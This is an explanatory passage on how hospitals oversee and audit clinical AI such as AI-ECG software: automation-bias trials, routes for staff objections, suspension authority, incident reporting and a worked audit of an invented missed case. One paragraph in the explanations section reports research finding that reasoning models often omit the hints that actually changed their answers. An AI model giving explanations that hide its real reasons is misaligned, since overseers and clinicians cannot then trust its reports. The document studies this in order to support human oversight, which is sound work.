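Computers have interpreted ECGs for decades, so cardiology has long had evidence on whether clinicians catch a computer's errors. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, ran a randomised crossover trial in which 30 medical residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. Overall accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.4% with the computer's help. When the computer's interpretation was wrong, residents made the same error 67.7% of the time if they had seen it and 34.6% of the time if they had not.

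The same thing happens with real patients. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) describes 382 patients whose ECGs the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. The doctor who ordered the test failed to correct the label for 92 of them, and 39 received inappropriate drugs, including anticoagulants.

More recent experiments use AI advice:

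- Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with heart failure as one possible cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Advice from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Adding image-based explanations to the biased advice still left accuracy 9.1 points lower, which was not a significant improvement.
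- Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had training in using AI. Each worked through six cases with a language model's advice. One group received errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%, against 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice and not whether the doctors would have done better alone.
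- Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

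These results come from different tasks, so the percentages can't be ranked. They all show that clinicians follow some wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that training does not prevent this. None of the experiments gave clinicians a false negative from an AI-ECG, where deferring to the AI means doing nothing.

Two 2026 studies asked clinicians about challenging AI. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), specialists in nephrology and obstetrics questioned the AI most in grey-area cases and when missing something would have serious consequences. The invented patient's score was in a grey area, but a clinician could not see this on a display without the score.

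*CHORAL* (2026) compares a single language-model agent with a multi-agent system that offers alternative interpretations of mental-health data. Clinicians rated the multi-agent system higher for helping them find grounds to challenge it (a mean of 5.07, against 4.45 for the single agent) and for helping them identify other interpretations (1.16 higher). Showing clinicians a second plausible interpretation may therefore make it easier for them to object to an AI's advice. However, these ratings are opinions, and clinicians who feel able to challenge a system may still miss its errors.

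### The route for one objection

Ngwu's viewpoint in JMIR Cardio proposes a pathway for AI-ECG. It has a single author and reports no trial of the pathway in a hospital.

Ngwu would send each result to a named clinician or results team, with a clear recommendation for clinical review and, where appropriate, an echocardiogram. Written instructions would cover urgency, referral options, and what to do if the patient has had a recent scan or there is another explanation for the result. Nobody would diagnose heart failure or start treatment based on the AI-ECG alone. The hospital would delay the launch if it was unclear who would receive results or if it lacked the capacity for confirmatory tests.

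The worked example mainly follows results that prompt a scan, so it gives little guidance on negative results that a clinician doubts. The proposal also sets no deadline for answering an objection. The route below covers both, with suggested deadlines.

1. **Correct a wrong input.** If the software used the wrong age or recording, the clinician corrects it and runs the analysis again. The new result gets its own decision record, linked to the old one, which stays unchanged.

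2. **Record the disagreement and a reason.** A short menu is enough: wrong input, patient outside the intended population, conflict with symptoms, conflict with another test, or other. Anyone caring for the patient should be able to use it, including nurses. The entry goes into the decision record and to the responsible clinician at once. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with advice that stays in the patient's record. A brief reason noted at the time is some protection, because it shows that they considered the advice.

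3. **Act on clinical judgement.** The clinician can override the result and does not wait for a reply before treating the patient.

4. **Get a confirming test or a second opinion.** For an AI-ECG this usually means an echocardiogram. Where no such test exists, a colleague can review the case.

5. **Receive a reply by a set date.** A named person acknowledges the objection within one working day and answers within five. If the manufacturer has to supply its records within two working days, that leaves three for a replay.

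The reply should say what the reviewer checked, what they found and what will happen next. "The system performed as expected" is not a reasoned reply. A good reply to the nurse would have been: "The software analysed the right ECG. It scored 0.47 against a threshold of 0.50, and it does not use symptoms. A negative result is no reason to delay a scan in a breathless patient." A reply within five working days of 3 March would have arrived by 10 March, 70 days before the admission.

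The third and fourth steps leave room for judgement because fixed rules work badly. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three such rules using an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a high risk of bleeding. The AI recommends full-dose blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring.

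A rule of deferring to the AI puts its accuracy above everything else, including what the patient has told the doctor about past treatment. A rule that humans may overrule the AI doesn't specify when they should, and could lead them to reject good advice. The third rule, proposed by Kempt and Nagel, requires a second doctor's opinion whenever the AI contradicts the first doctor. This adds expertise, but it takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues point out that disagreement can also be useful, because the AI's advice might lead the doctor to choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had first proposed.

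Their criticism of the second-opinion rule is weaker for the invented AI-ECG case, because an echocardiogram can settle the question and the patient was not in immediate danger. But they warn that agreement between clinician and AI can also be a problem. In this case, the clinician and the software agreed on 3 March. The disagreement came from the nurse, so a rule that applied only when the clinician and the software disagreed would not have helped.

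*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on observations of breast cancer screening and treatment-planning meetings. It concludes that health professionals make themselves accountable to one another and to their organisation. Most work on trustworthy AI considers only one user and one system. If a nurse's objection goes only into a comment box, the colleagues who could act on it will not see it.

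### Objections in the tetanus pilot

MedLog's pilot in Ho Chi Minh City is a practical example of recorded disagreement. A model used pulse signals from wearable sensors to predict whether tetanus patients would get worse. Over 289 days, the pilot produced 3,406 records for 15 patients, and clinicians annotated 1,105 of them (32%). The records also showed whether staff responded to each alert or ignored it.

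For one patient, the researchers compared the alerts with the time at which severe disease began:

| Group of alerts | Number | Mean heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed severe disease | 8 | 142 |
| Clinician dismissed or doubted the alert, but severe disease began within 6 hours | 5 | 137 |
| False alert, more than 6 hours from any such change | 20 | 126 |

The five doubted alerts resembled the confirmed ones in heart rate and in the shape of the pulse wave. This suggests the model was detecting real deterioration before the clinicians recognised it. However, the evidence comes from one patient, whom the researchers chose as representative, and the grouping of the alerts depends on the 6-hour limit. The same patient also had 20 false alerts, so it was reasonable to doubt an alert.

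Staff ignored alerts more often in patients with the most severe disease. *A global log for medical AI* suggests that staff may have had alert fatigue, been unsure what an alert meant, or already known how ill the patient was. The analysis of responses covered only 06:00 to 16:00, but the model's highest-confidence alerts made up 39.8% of alerts at night, against 14.6% by day. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about how staff treated many of these high-confidence alerts.

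### Why override rates are ambiguous

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the software or the staff are doing well. Suppose that two wards each receive 1,000 negative AI-ECG results:

| | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, each followed by a scan | 40 | 40 |
| Scans that find a low ejection fraction | 12 | 1 |
| Other patients later found to have had one at the time | 2 | 15 |

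An override rate doesn't show how well staff catch the software's mistakes. North ward and South ward both have a rate of 4%, but staff on North ward recognise most of the patients the software misses, while staff on South ward recognise hardly any. A falling rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or staff may have stopped checking. A target for overrides would make the rate even harder to interpret, because staff could meet it by clicking "override" without checking the patient.

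Comparing the software's results with echocardiograms can mislead, because doctors scan far more patients with positive results. Take the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 400 of whom have a low ejection fraction. The software finds 340 of them and wrongly flags 960 of the other 9,600. Suppose the hospital scans 80% of patients with a positive result and 5% of those with a negative one.

| | All patients | Scanned patients only |
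|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, positive result | 340 | 272 |
| Low ejection fraction, negative result | 60 | 3 |
| **Sensitivity** | **85%** | **99%** |
| Normal, positive result | 960 | 768 |
| Normal, negative result | 8,640 | 432 |
| **Specificity** | **90%** | **36%** |

A hospital that looked only at scanned patients would think the software misses almost nobody. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The hospital can correct for it by dividing each group's count by the share of that group scanned, which gives 340 (272 / 0.8) and 60 (3 / 0.05). But this works only if the scanned patients are typical of their group, and they may not be, because clinicians tend to scan patients who are breathless.

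Scanning a random sample of negative patients avoids the problem, but 500 such scans would find only three or four missed cases. A cheaper check is to search each month for patients admitted with heart failure after a negative result, which would have found the invented patient in May. But this check misses people who go to another hospital, and it can't show who already had a weak heart at the time of the ECG.

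### From single objections to the whole system

The hospital in Bern silenced its system's first-hour alarms because intensive-care clinicians had complained about them. The logs showed that these alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated.

Somebody has to look for such patterns. Ngwu proposes a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight group with clinical, informatics, data-science, safety, privacy and legal expertise. A small hospital could give the work to an existing safety committee. The owner might read every objection weekly, and the group might review the totals monthly by reason, ward, patient group and software version. They should also look for wards where clinicians never object.

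A hospital can't suspend the software every time it misses a patient. On the figures above, a hospital that analyses 100,000 ECGs a year would expect to miss about 600 people, so the software would be permanently off. Some faults justify stopping at once, such as results attached to the wrong patients or an unapproved version in use. For missed cases, the hospital should compare each month's count with its usual count. If the monthly search usually finds five, finding twelve should prompt an urgent review, because chance alone would produce twelve or more about once in 15 years.

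The Bern log shows why a statistical warning should lead to a review before a shutdown. The hospital's system tracked the gap in accuracy between men and women with a running total of deviations. In early February 2026 the total reached 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. *A global log for medical AI* attributes the spike to small numbers of patients. An automatic shutdown at the limit would have silenced the alarm for everyone, probably because of chance.

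The authority to stop also has to be clear before anything goes wrong. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the tool across a unit, and bringing it back. A workable division is:

- Any clinician can disregard a result for their own patient.
- The senior clinician on duty can suspend the tool on a unit at any hour, without the manufacturer's permission, and must tell the owner.
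- The owner can suspend it across the hospital, restrict it to certain patients or return to an earlier version.
- Only the oversight group can restart it, after recording the cause and the evidence that the hospital has fixed it.

Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it, but stopping also carries risks. In the Taiwanese trial, alerts led to more diagnoses, so some patients would go undiagnosed while an AI-ECG was off. If the problem is false reassurance, the hospital could hide negative results and keep showing positive ones. Before anyone turns off a deterioration alarm, the hospital needs to have extra bedside checks ready. Staff should practise switching tools off, including at night, and someone must review the results a tool gave before it was stopped.

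### Telling the manufacturer and the regulator

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. The definition of a serious incident covers indirect harm, so a delayed diagnosis can qualify. But an incident generally requires a malfunction, a decline in performance or inadequate information, and a manufacturer may argue that a miss within the published error rate is none of these. Manufacturers must also report significant increases in less serious incidents, which is one reason for clinicians to tell them about individual misses.

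Hospital staff can report to the national authority, and national law determines whether they must. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. For medical devices, the provider's reports under the Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and physical harm falls under medical device law.

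In the US, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Hospitals normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Manufacturers then have 30 days to report to the FDA, or 5 working days if they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, although anyone can do so voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme. These duties don't cover software that is exempt from device regulation.

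The resulting reports are often poor evidence about AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving such devices and traced 82% of them to problems with the data going into the device. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Neither study includes unreported events, and a false negative is especially easy to overlook because the device appears to be working normally.

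On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework. Its existing network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, so it is too early to judge the project.

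Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides when it is a formality. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray that software has interpreted, the hospital can't tell how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital has to define what reviewers should check and then audit whether the check works. For example, it can give staff practice cases with known errors, clearly separated from real care, and count how many errors they catch.

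A hospital can make its own reports more useful now by attaching the decision record. For the invented patient, that means the event identifier, version 2.3, the score and threshold, the ECG's hash, the replay result, and the times when staff opened the AI result and the blood test. The report should state that nobody measured her ejection fraction in March. It should also include the nurse's comment, which someone will have to retrieve from the ECG viewer.

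## Auditing one case from start to finish

After the patient's admission on 19 May, the hospital asks a cardiologist who took no part in her care to audit the case, with help from a data scientist. They work through nine steps: secure the records, build the timeline, verify integrity, replay the model, test altered inputs, compare similar patients, interview those involved, assign causes and recommend changes. The case and all its results are invented.

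### Where the method comes from

Procedures of this kind go back to Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, who adapted a framework that Raji and colleagues had written for AI in general. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping** defines what the software is for, what it should achieve, and which outcomes are so severe that they should never happen.
2. **Mapping** traces the clinical pathway around the software, lists what could go wrong at each point and ranks the risks.
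3. **Artifact collection** gathers the model or access to it, descriptions of the data, and earlier evaluations.
4. **Testing** looks for common features among the errors, compares subgroups of patients, and alters inputs to see how the model behaves.
5. **Reflection** decides what to change and whether to keep using the software.

The ranking uses an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. Auditors score each risk for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. In an example from *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, an improper input 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and a model that is not robust 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The model ranks highest largely because staff would hardly ever notice the fault. Liu and colleagues warn that these scores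 only rank risks and do not measure safety.

They also distinguish an error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions. Their main example is software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, which was wrong in 2.5% of all cases. The auditor noticed many abnormal bones among the errors, labelled every such case in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. According to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the same audit found that sensitivity had dropped at the threshold fixed in advance. The two problems need different remedies, because changing the threshold does not make the model better at reading abnormal bones.

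This method examines a whole system. An audit of one patient's case can use the same tests, but it first requires a timeline, an integrity check and a replay.

Later work has mostly tried to make audits continuous and connect them to individual cases. In a worked example in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, a hospital links a patient's complaint to the model version and reviews it together with comparable cases, and one severe event is enough to start a formal safety review. The radiology group in *State of the AI* has had a separate monitoring plan for each of its algorithms since spring 2024. *Toward universal representations of the living* proposes training a second model to predict the hospital or device from the first model's internal features. If the second model predicts well, the first has information it could use as a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that the first model uses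 it.

In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) used decision logs to look for gender bias. They built the bias into 1,000 synthetic patient records and trained two models on them. The simpler model's sensitivity differed by about 26 percentage points between men and women. The more complex model's gap was under 6 points, which could be due to chance. The simulation shows that logs can reveal a bias the researchers planted, but finding an unknown bias in a hospital is much harder.

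Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out an audit, because few people have both the clinical and the computing skills. They favour joint audits by developers and users. This suits routine audits but is awkward when the patient may sue either of them.

### Records, timeline and integrity

The auditor first asks the hospital, the manufacturer and the health-record vendor to stop deleting anything about the case. The auditor then copies the decision record, the waveform, the comments in the ECG viewer, the access and laboratory logs, the clinical notes and the archived version 2.3, and stores a hash of each copy. This step fails if something is missing. The auditor can detect this when one source contains an event that another lacks. Here the nurse's comment is in the viewer but not in the decision record.

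| Time | Event | What the clinician had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:14 | AI-ECG reports "negative" | A breathless patient |
| 09:20 | Clinician opens the result and puts off the scan | The above and "negative", without the score |
| 09:40 | Nurse types "disagree, symptoms" | No change |
| 14:40 | Raised blood test reaches the chart | No change |
| 4 March | Clinician opens the blood test; the scan stays postponed | All of the above except the nurse's comment |
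| 20 April | Version 2.4 replaces version 2.3 | No change |
| 19 May | Admission with an ejection fraction of 30% | The ejection fraction |

A timeline is unreliable if its events are in an impossible order, which usually means a clock is wrong. Knowing the outcome can also bias how the auditor reads it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge cases in which a patient had come to harm. When they changed only the outcome, from a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings in which care was judged appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The auditor therefore asks a second cardiologist to judge each decision made on 3 and 4 March using only the timeline rows up to that decision, and doesn't mention the admission.

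To verify integrity, the auditor checks the waveform's hash, the hash chain, the signatures and the clocks. In this case everything matches. If there had been a mismatch, nobody could have relied on the entry until someone had explained it.

### Replaying the ECG and altering it

The replayed score matches the logged score within the tolerance. If the gap had been larger, the auditor would have rechecked the recording, the software and the log before continuing.

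The auditor next changes the input deliberately to see how easily the result could have been different, which a replay can't show. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing, and describe researchers who showed that side markers and shoulder position could mislead a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. For ECGs, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* lists noise, lead placement and filtering as everyday variations that can cause a model to fail if it was trained on too narrow a range of signals. The auditor can run these tests without seeing inside the model, as long as they can submit recordings and receive scores. Liu and colleagues think every developer should allow this.

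| Change to the stored recording | Score from version 2.3 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | Negative |
| Age 68 instead of 58 | 0.484 | Negative |
| Male instead of female | 0.476 | Negative |
| Stronger filter for muscle noise | 0.463 | Negative |
| Slight random noise, 100 copies | 0.44 to 0.51 | 94 negative, 6 positive |
| Arm electrodes swapped | None | Rejected by the quality check |

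The software would fail this test if a harmless change, such as a different filter, moved the score a long way, say from 0.47 to 0.70, or if it accepted the ECG with swapped electrodes and scored it as usual. Neither happens. The noisy copies show that ordinary interference could have pushed her score over the threshold, but they don't show that her result was wrong. The auditor also makes the same changes to 50 other ECGs to find out whether a shift of 0.014 is large or small for this model.

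### What explanations are worth as evidence

If the patient's lawyer asks why the software scored her 0.47, the manufacturer may offer a saliency map, which colours the parts of an ECG or image that most influenced the score. A map can reveal a crude shortcut, such as relying on a label in the corner of an X-ray. But if it highlights the end of each heartbeat on her ECG, it doesn't show whether the height, width or timing of the wave mattered.

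The saliency map may not reflect the model's calculation at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image models with random numbers. This destroys whatever a model has learned, so its maps should change completely, but some methods produced much the same maps as before. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) found that all seven methods they tested were worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities. That result is harder to interpret, because a map that highlights the wrong area may correctly show that the model relied on that area.

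Both studies used images, so an auditor should test an ECG map directly. One way is to flatten the highlighted stretch of the recording and score the recording again, then repeat this with other stretches of equal length. If flattening the other stretches changes the score just as much, the map is worthless as evidence.

Feature scores suit models with named inputs, such as deterioration alarms. The common Shapley method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect across those orders. Suppose an alarm gives a risk of 0.10 for a typical patient, 0.20 with this patient's lactate, 0.16 with her pulse and 0.30 with both. Lactate adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its score is 0.12. The pulse adds 0.06 or 0.10, so its score is 0.08. The two scores add up to the full rise of 0.20. They depend on who counts as typical, and they describe the model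 rather than the illness. In the Bern unit, a feature score might have correctly shown that an old lactate result was lowering the model's risk estimate, yet dangerously misled staff about the patient.

A language model's explanation can be convincing without giving the real reasons for its advice. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, so the version in use needs its own test. If the model wrote that no scan was necessary because the blood test was normal, the auditor can change the blood test to abnormal and run the prompt again several times. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't decide it, though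 the text is still good evidence of what the clinician read.

Some researchers conclude that validated performance matters more than explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't justify an individual decision, and that thorough validation protects patients better. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* likewise accepts models that nobody can interpret, provided users acknowledge the limits and match the use to the clinical risk. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors know the chemistry behind a laboratory test but can't explain why one patient got a particular result.

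Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) make that comparison in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, but they take the opposite side. They argue that even a validated system makes random errors, as well as systematic ones in patients unlike those it learned from. A doctor who can see which features drove a prediction has a chance of spotting a bad one. Explanations can also reveal faults before validation begins. One model at Mount Sinai hospital seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine and performed much worse elsewhere. Amann and colleagues would accept performance alone only where explanation is impossible.

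The reply is a good argument for checking individual results, but not for relying on today's explanation methods to do it. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. Liu and colleagues use saliency maps only to explore errors and say the maps are too weak to be used alone to assess risk. Likewise, the auditor in the invented case may use a map to choose which part of the ECG to alter next, but bases the findings on the replay, the altered inputs and the comparison with other patients.

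### Similar patients and the people involved

The auditor then checks whether the software does badly with patients like her. In the hospital's test on 10,000 ECGs, version 2.3 missed 60 of 400 affected patients, or 15%. Suppose 40 of the 400 were women aged 50 to 65, and it missed 7 of them, or 17.5%. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 9% to 32%, so the test gives no sign of a failure mode in this group but can't rule one out.

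A failure mode would appear as a rate far above 15% that persisted in a new set of patients. The new set matters because an auditor who compares 20 subgroups should expect about one to look unusual by chance. Liu and colleagues treat a subgroup result as a lead to follow up in a larger sample.

The auditor reviews the records before the interviews, to know what to ask. Each person gives their own account before seeing the timeline, because people tend to fit their memories to a document in front of them. The clinician says "negative" seemed to make a weak heart unlikely, and the plan was to reconsider at the next visit. On 4 March the raised blood test was one of about 40 results to read, and the clinician did not connect it with the postponed scan. The nurse believed comments in the viewer went to cardiology, but the viewer's administrator says they were not sent to anyone.

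This step fails if an account contradicts the logs or another account and the auditor picks one version without saying so. The report should give both versions. The step also fails if staff expect punishment and say as little as possible, so the auditor explains beforehand who will read the interview notes.

The manufacturer should also explain to the auditor why it chose a threshold of 0.50 and why it released version 2.4, which gives the same ECG a score of 0.56.

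### Four causes and what to do about them

For each possible cause, the auditor asks whether what happened differed from what should have happened, who controlled it, and whether acting differently would have led to an earlier scan.

| Finding | Departure from what should have happened? | Who controlled it | Would it have led to an earlier scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible model error | No, it is within the stated error rate | Manufacturer | Yes, if a positive result had prompted one |
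| Threshold of 0.50 | No, but nobody at the hospital had reviewed it | Manufacturer and hospital | Yes, at 0.45 |
| Late blood test | Not at 09:20; yes from 4 March | Clinician and hospital | Probably, up to 76 days before admission |
| Unread objection | Yes | Hospital | Probably, about 70 days before admission |

The model may not have made an error, but the auditor cannot be sure because nobody measured her ejection fraction in March. If it was already low, she was one of the 15 in every 100 affected patients whom version 2.3 misses, assuming its instructions state a sensitivity of 85%. Replaying the case, altering the inputs and checking similar patients showed no sign of a defect. The auditor would have reached a different conclusion if the software had analysed the wrong ECG, run an outdated version or missed half of the affected women her age.

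The 0.50 threshold reduced a borderline score to a plain "negative". That doesn't make 0.50 wrong, but choosing a threshold means deciding how many scans to do for each patient found. The hospital had accepted the manufacturer's threshold without considering its own patients or scanning capacity.

The blood test result arrived after the 09:20 decision but before the one on 4 March. The second cardiologist, still unaware of the outcome, would have ordered the scan that day. The auditor records this as a missed opportunity for which the hospital shares responsibility, because its system did not link new results to postponed tests.

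The clearest failure is that nobody read the objection. A member of staff noticed the conflict on the first morning and wrote it down in the place the hospital provided.

Merging these findings into one verdict would leave some of the problems unfixed. If the verdict were that "the AI missed her", the manufacturer would have to fix a model that worked as described, while the hospital kept its unread comment box. Concluding that the clinician should have known better would leave the threshold and the display unchanged.

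The auditor makes five recommendations, each with an owner and a date:

- Send every comment in the viewer to a named person and to the decision record. To check this, staff enter test comments each month and time the replies.
- Remind the clinician of a postponed scan when a related blood test comes back raised.
- Ask the manufacturer to show the score, or at least the word "borderline", for results just below the threshold.
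- Have the oversight group review the threshold using local data.
- Look back at other patients whose scores fell just below it.

### Looking back at other patients

Version 2.3 read 8,000 ECGs at the hospital, one for each patient, and 2.5% of them scored between 0.45 and 0.50:

8,000 × 0.025 = 200 patients to recall

If 10% of the 200 patients have a low ejection fraction, scanning them all would find 20 people, or one for every ten scans. At eight scans a day, one sonographer would need 25 working days, so the hospital should start with patients who had symptoms and leave out anyone who has had a scan since.

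The look-back doesn't find everyone. If the 8,000 patients resemble the hospital's test set, 4% have a weak heart, and version 2.3 missed 15% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. It therefore gave negative results to 48 patients with weak hearts. The look-back found 20 of them, which leaves 28 among the roughly 6,760 people with scores below 0.45. Scanning that whole group would take around 240 scans for each person found, which few hospitals could justify. A hospital could instead write to these patients' doctors, explain that a negative result did not rule out a weak heart, and ask them to refer anyone who is breathless.

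Some of the 20 patients may have developed a weak heart after their ECG, as the invented patient may have, so the 20 cases are not all proven mistakes. The letter should tell patients that a scan is worthwhile now, without claiming that the software made a mistake.

### How much a clean sample proves

The hospital shouldn't wait for another admission before it looks at its records again. In a routine audit, someone draws records at random and checks, for example, that each has the right patient, version, threshold and reader. Suppose the auditor checks 300 records and finds no errors. If a proportion p of all records is faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate still compatible with the clean sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

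(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sample of 300 records contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 faulty records a year in a hospital that produces 100,000. When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean records. A single error among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

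By the same shortcut, if none of the first 50 scans in the look-back shows a low ejection fraction, the true share could still be about 6%, so it would be too early to stop.

Random samples are poor at finding faults concentrated in one machine or ward. If one ECG machine with a wrong clock produces 0.5% of the recordings, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore also draw some records from each machine and each ward. A computer can check every record for missing fields, mismatched hashes and impossible times, so people should concentrate on what it can't judge, such as whether the reply to an objection answered it.

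None of this measures diagnostic accuracy. A record can be complete and correct in every field and still describe a missed patient.

### Rating every step: the ClinTraj study

The AI-ECG gave one result, and the audit could judge the clinician's two decisions separately. A language-model adviser may make a dozen recommendations during a hospital stay, and an unsafe one can go unnoticed if the final diagnosis is correct. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) presents ClinTraj, an audit method for this problem.

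The researchers replayed 300 past cases in stages: 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 US cardiology admissions from the MIMIC-IV database, and 108 teaching cases from a public collection called ASCENT. At each stage, an AI system received only the results available by then, without the doctors' opinions, and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. On the others, they tested four systems that they could run on their own computers, partly because MIMIC-IV's rules prohibit sharing patient data with public AI services.

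Each decision received two ratings, one for clinical validity (0 to 2) and one for potential harm (0 to 3). The worst part of a decision set its rating, and a harm score of 2 or more made it potentially unsafe. Separate scales matter because a decision can be clinically poor but do little harm, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test. A language model rated every decision. For a sample of 300 complete runs, three annotators with clinical backgrounds also independently rated all 1,372 decisions, and senior physicians settled the serious disagreements. The main results are estimates from these human ratings, weighted to represent all the runs.

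| Among runs with an acceptable final diagnosis | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| At least one clinically unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

The intervals are wide (43% to 67% for the first figure), but the pattern appears in all three sources. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, took a potentially unsafe step in 35.2% of those. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent, which made up 42% of the failures physicians identified. Settling on a diagnosis too early made up 15%.

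The second experiment tested whether feedback helps. The researchers took 150 runs, stopped each at its first apparent error, and continued it from the same point with different feedback:

| Feedback | Original error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

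Rejection without an explanation worked hardly better than saying nothing. A full explanation usually removed the error, and it worked equally well whether written as a form or as ordinary prose. But only 39.6% of the explained cases ended safely, meaning that the error was gone, the decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared within two stages. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error and then ran into a new problem.

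The annotators judged that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own, so faulty corrections don't seem to be the main cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after newer results had made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explanation and 13% after a rejection alone. That fits their theory but leaves most of the new problems unexplained.

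The ratings measure potential harm in a simulation, and no patient received any of this advice. Clinicians disagreed a great deal about harm. When all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether a decision was potentially unsafe was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language-model judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard, so a hospital should not let a model do this rating alone. The judge also picked the 150 "first errors", and the physicians' standard confirmed only 84 of them. Among those 84, explanations still removed the error more often than bare rejections did, by 54 percentage points, but they also still introduced more new problems. The senior physicians who settled disagreements also co-wrote the study.

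Another of its experiments points to a risk in using a language model to review old cases. When the systems received the complete record at every stage, they were no better at the final diagnosis, but by the automated judge's count, 51.2% of their earlier decisions explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. If an auditor gives a model the invented patient's whole chart and asks whether the clinician should have ordered a scan at 09:20, the model is likely to base its answer on the blood test from 14:40.

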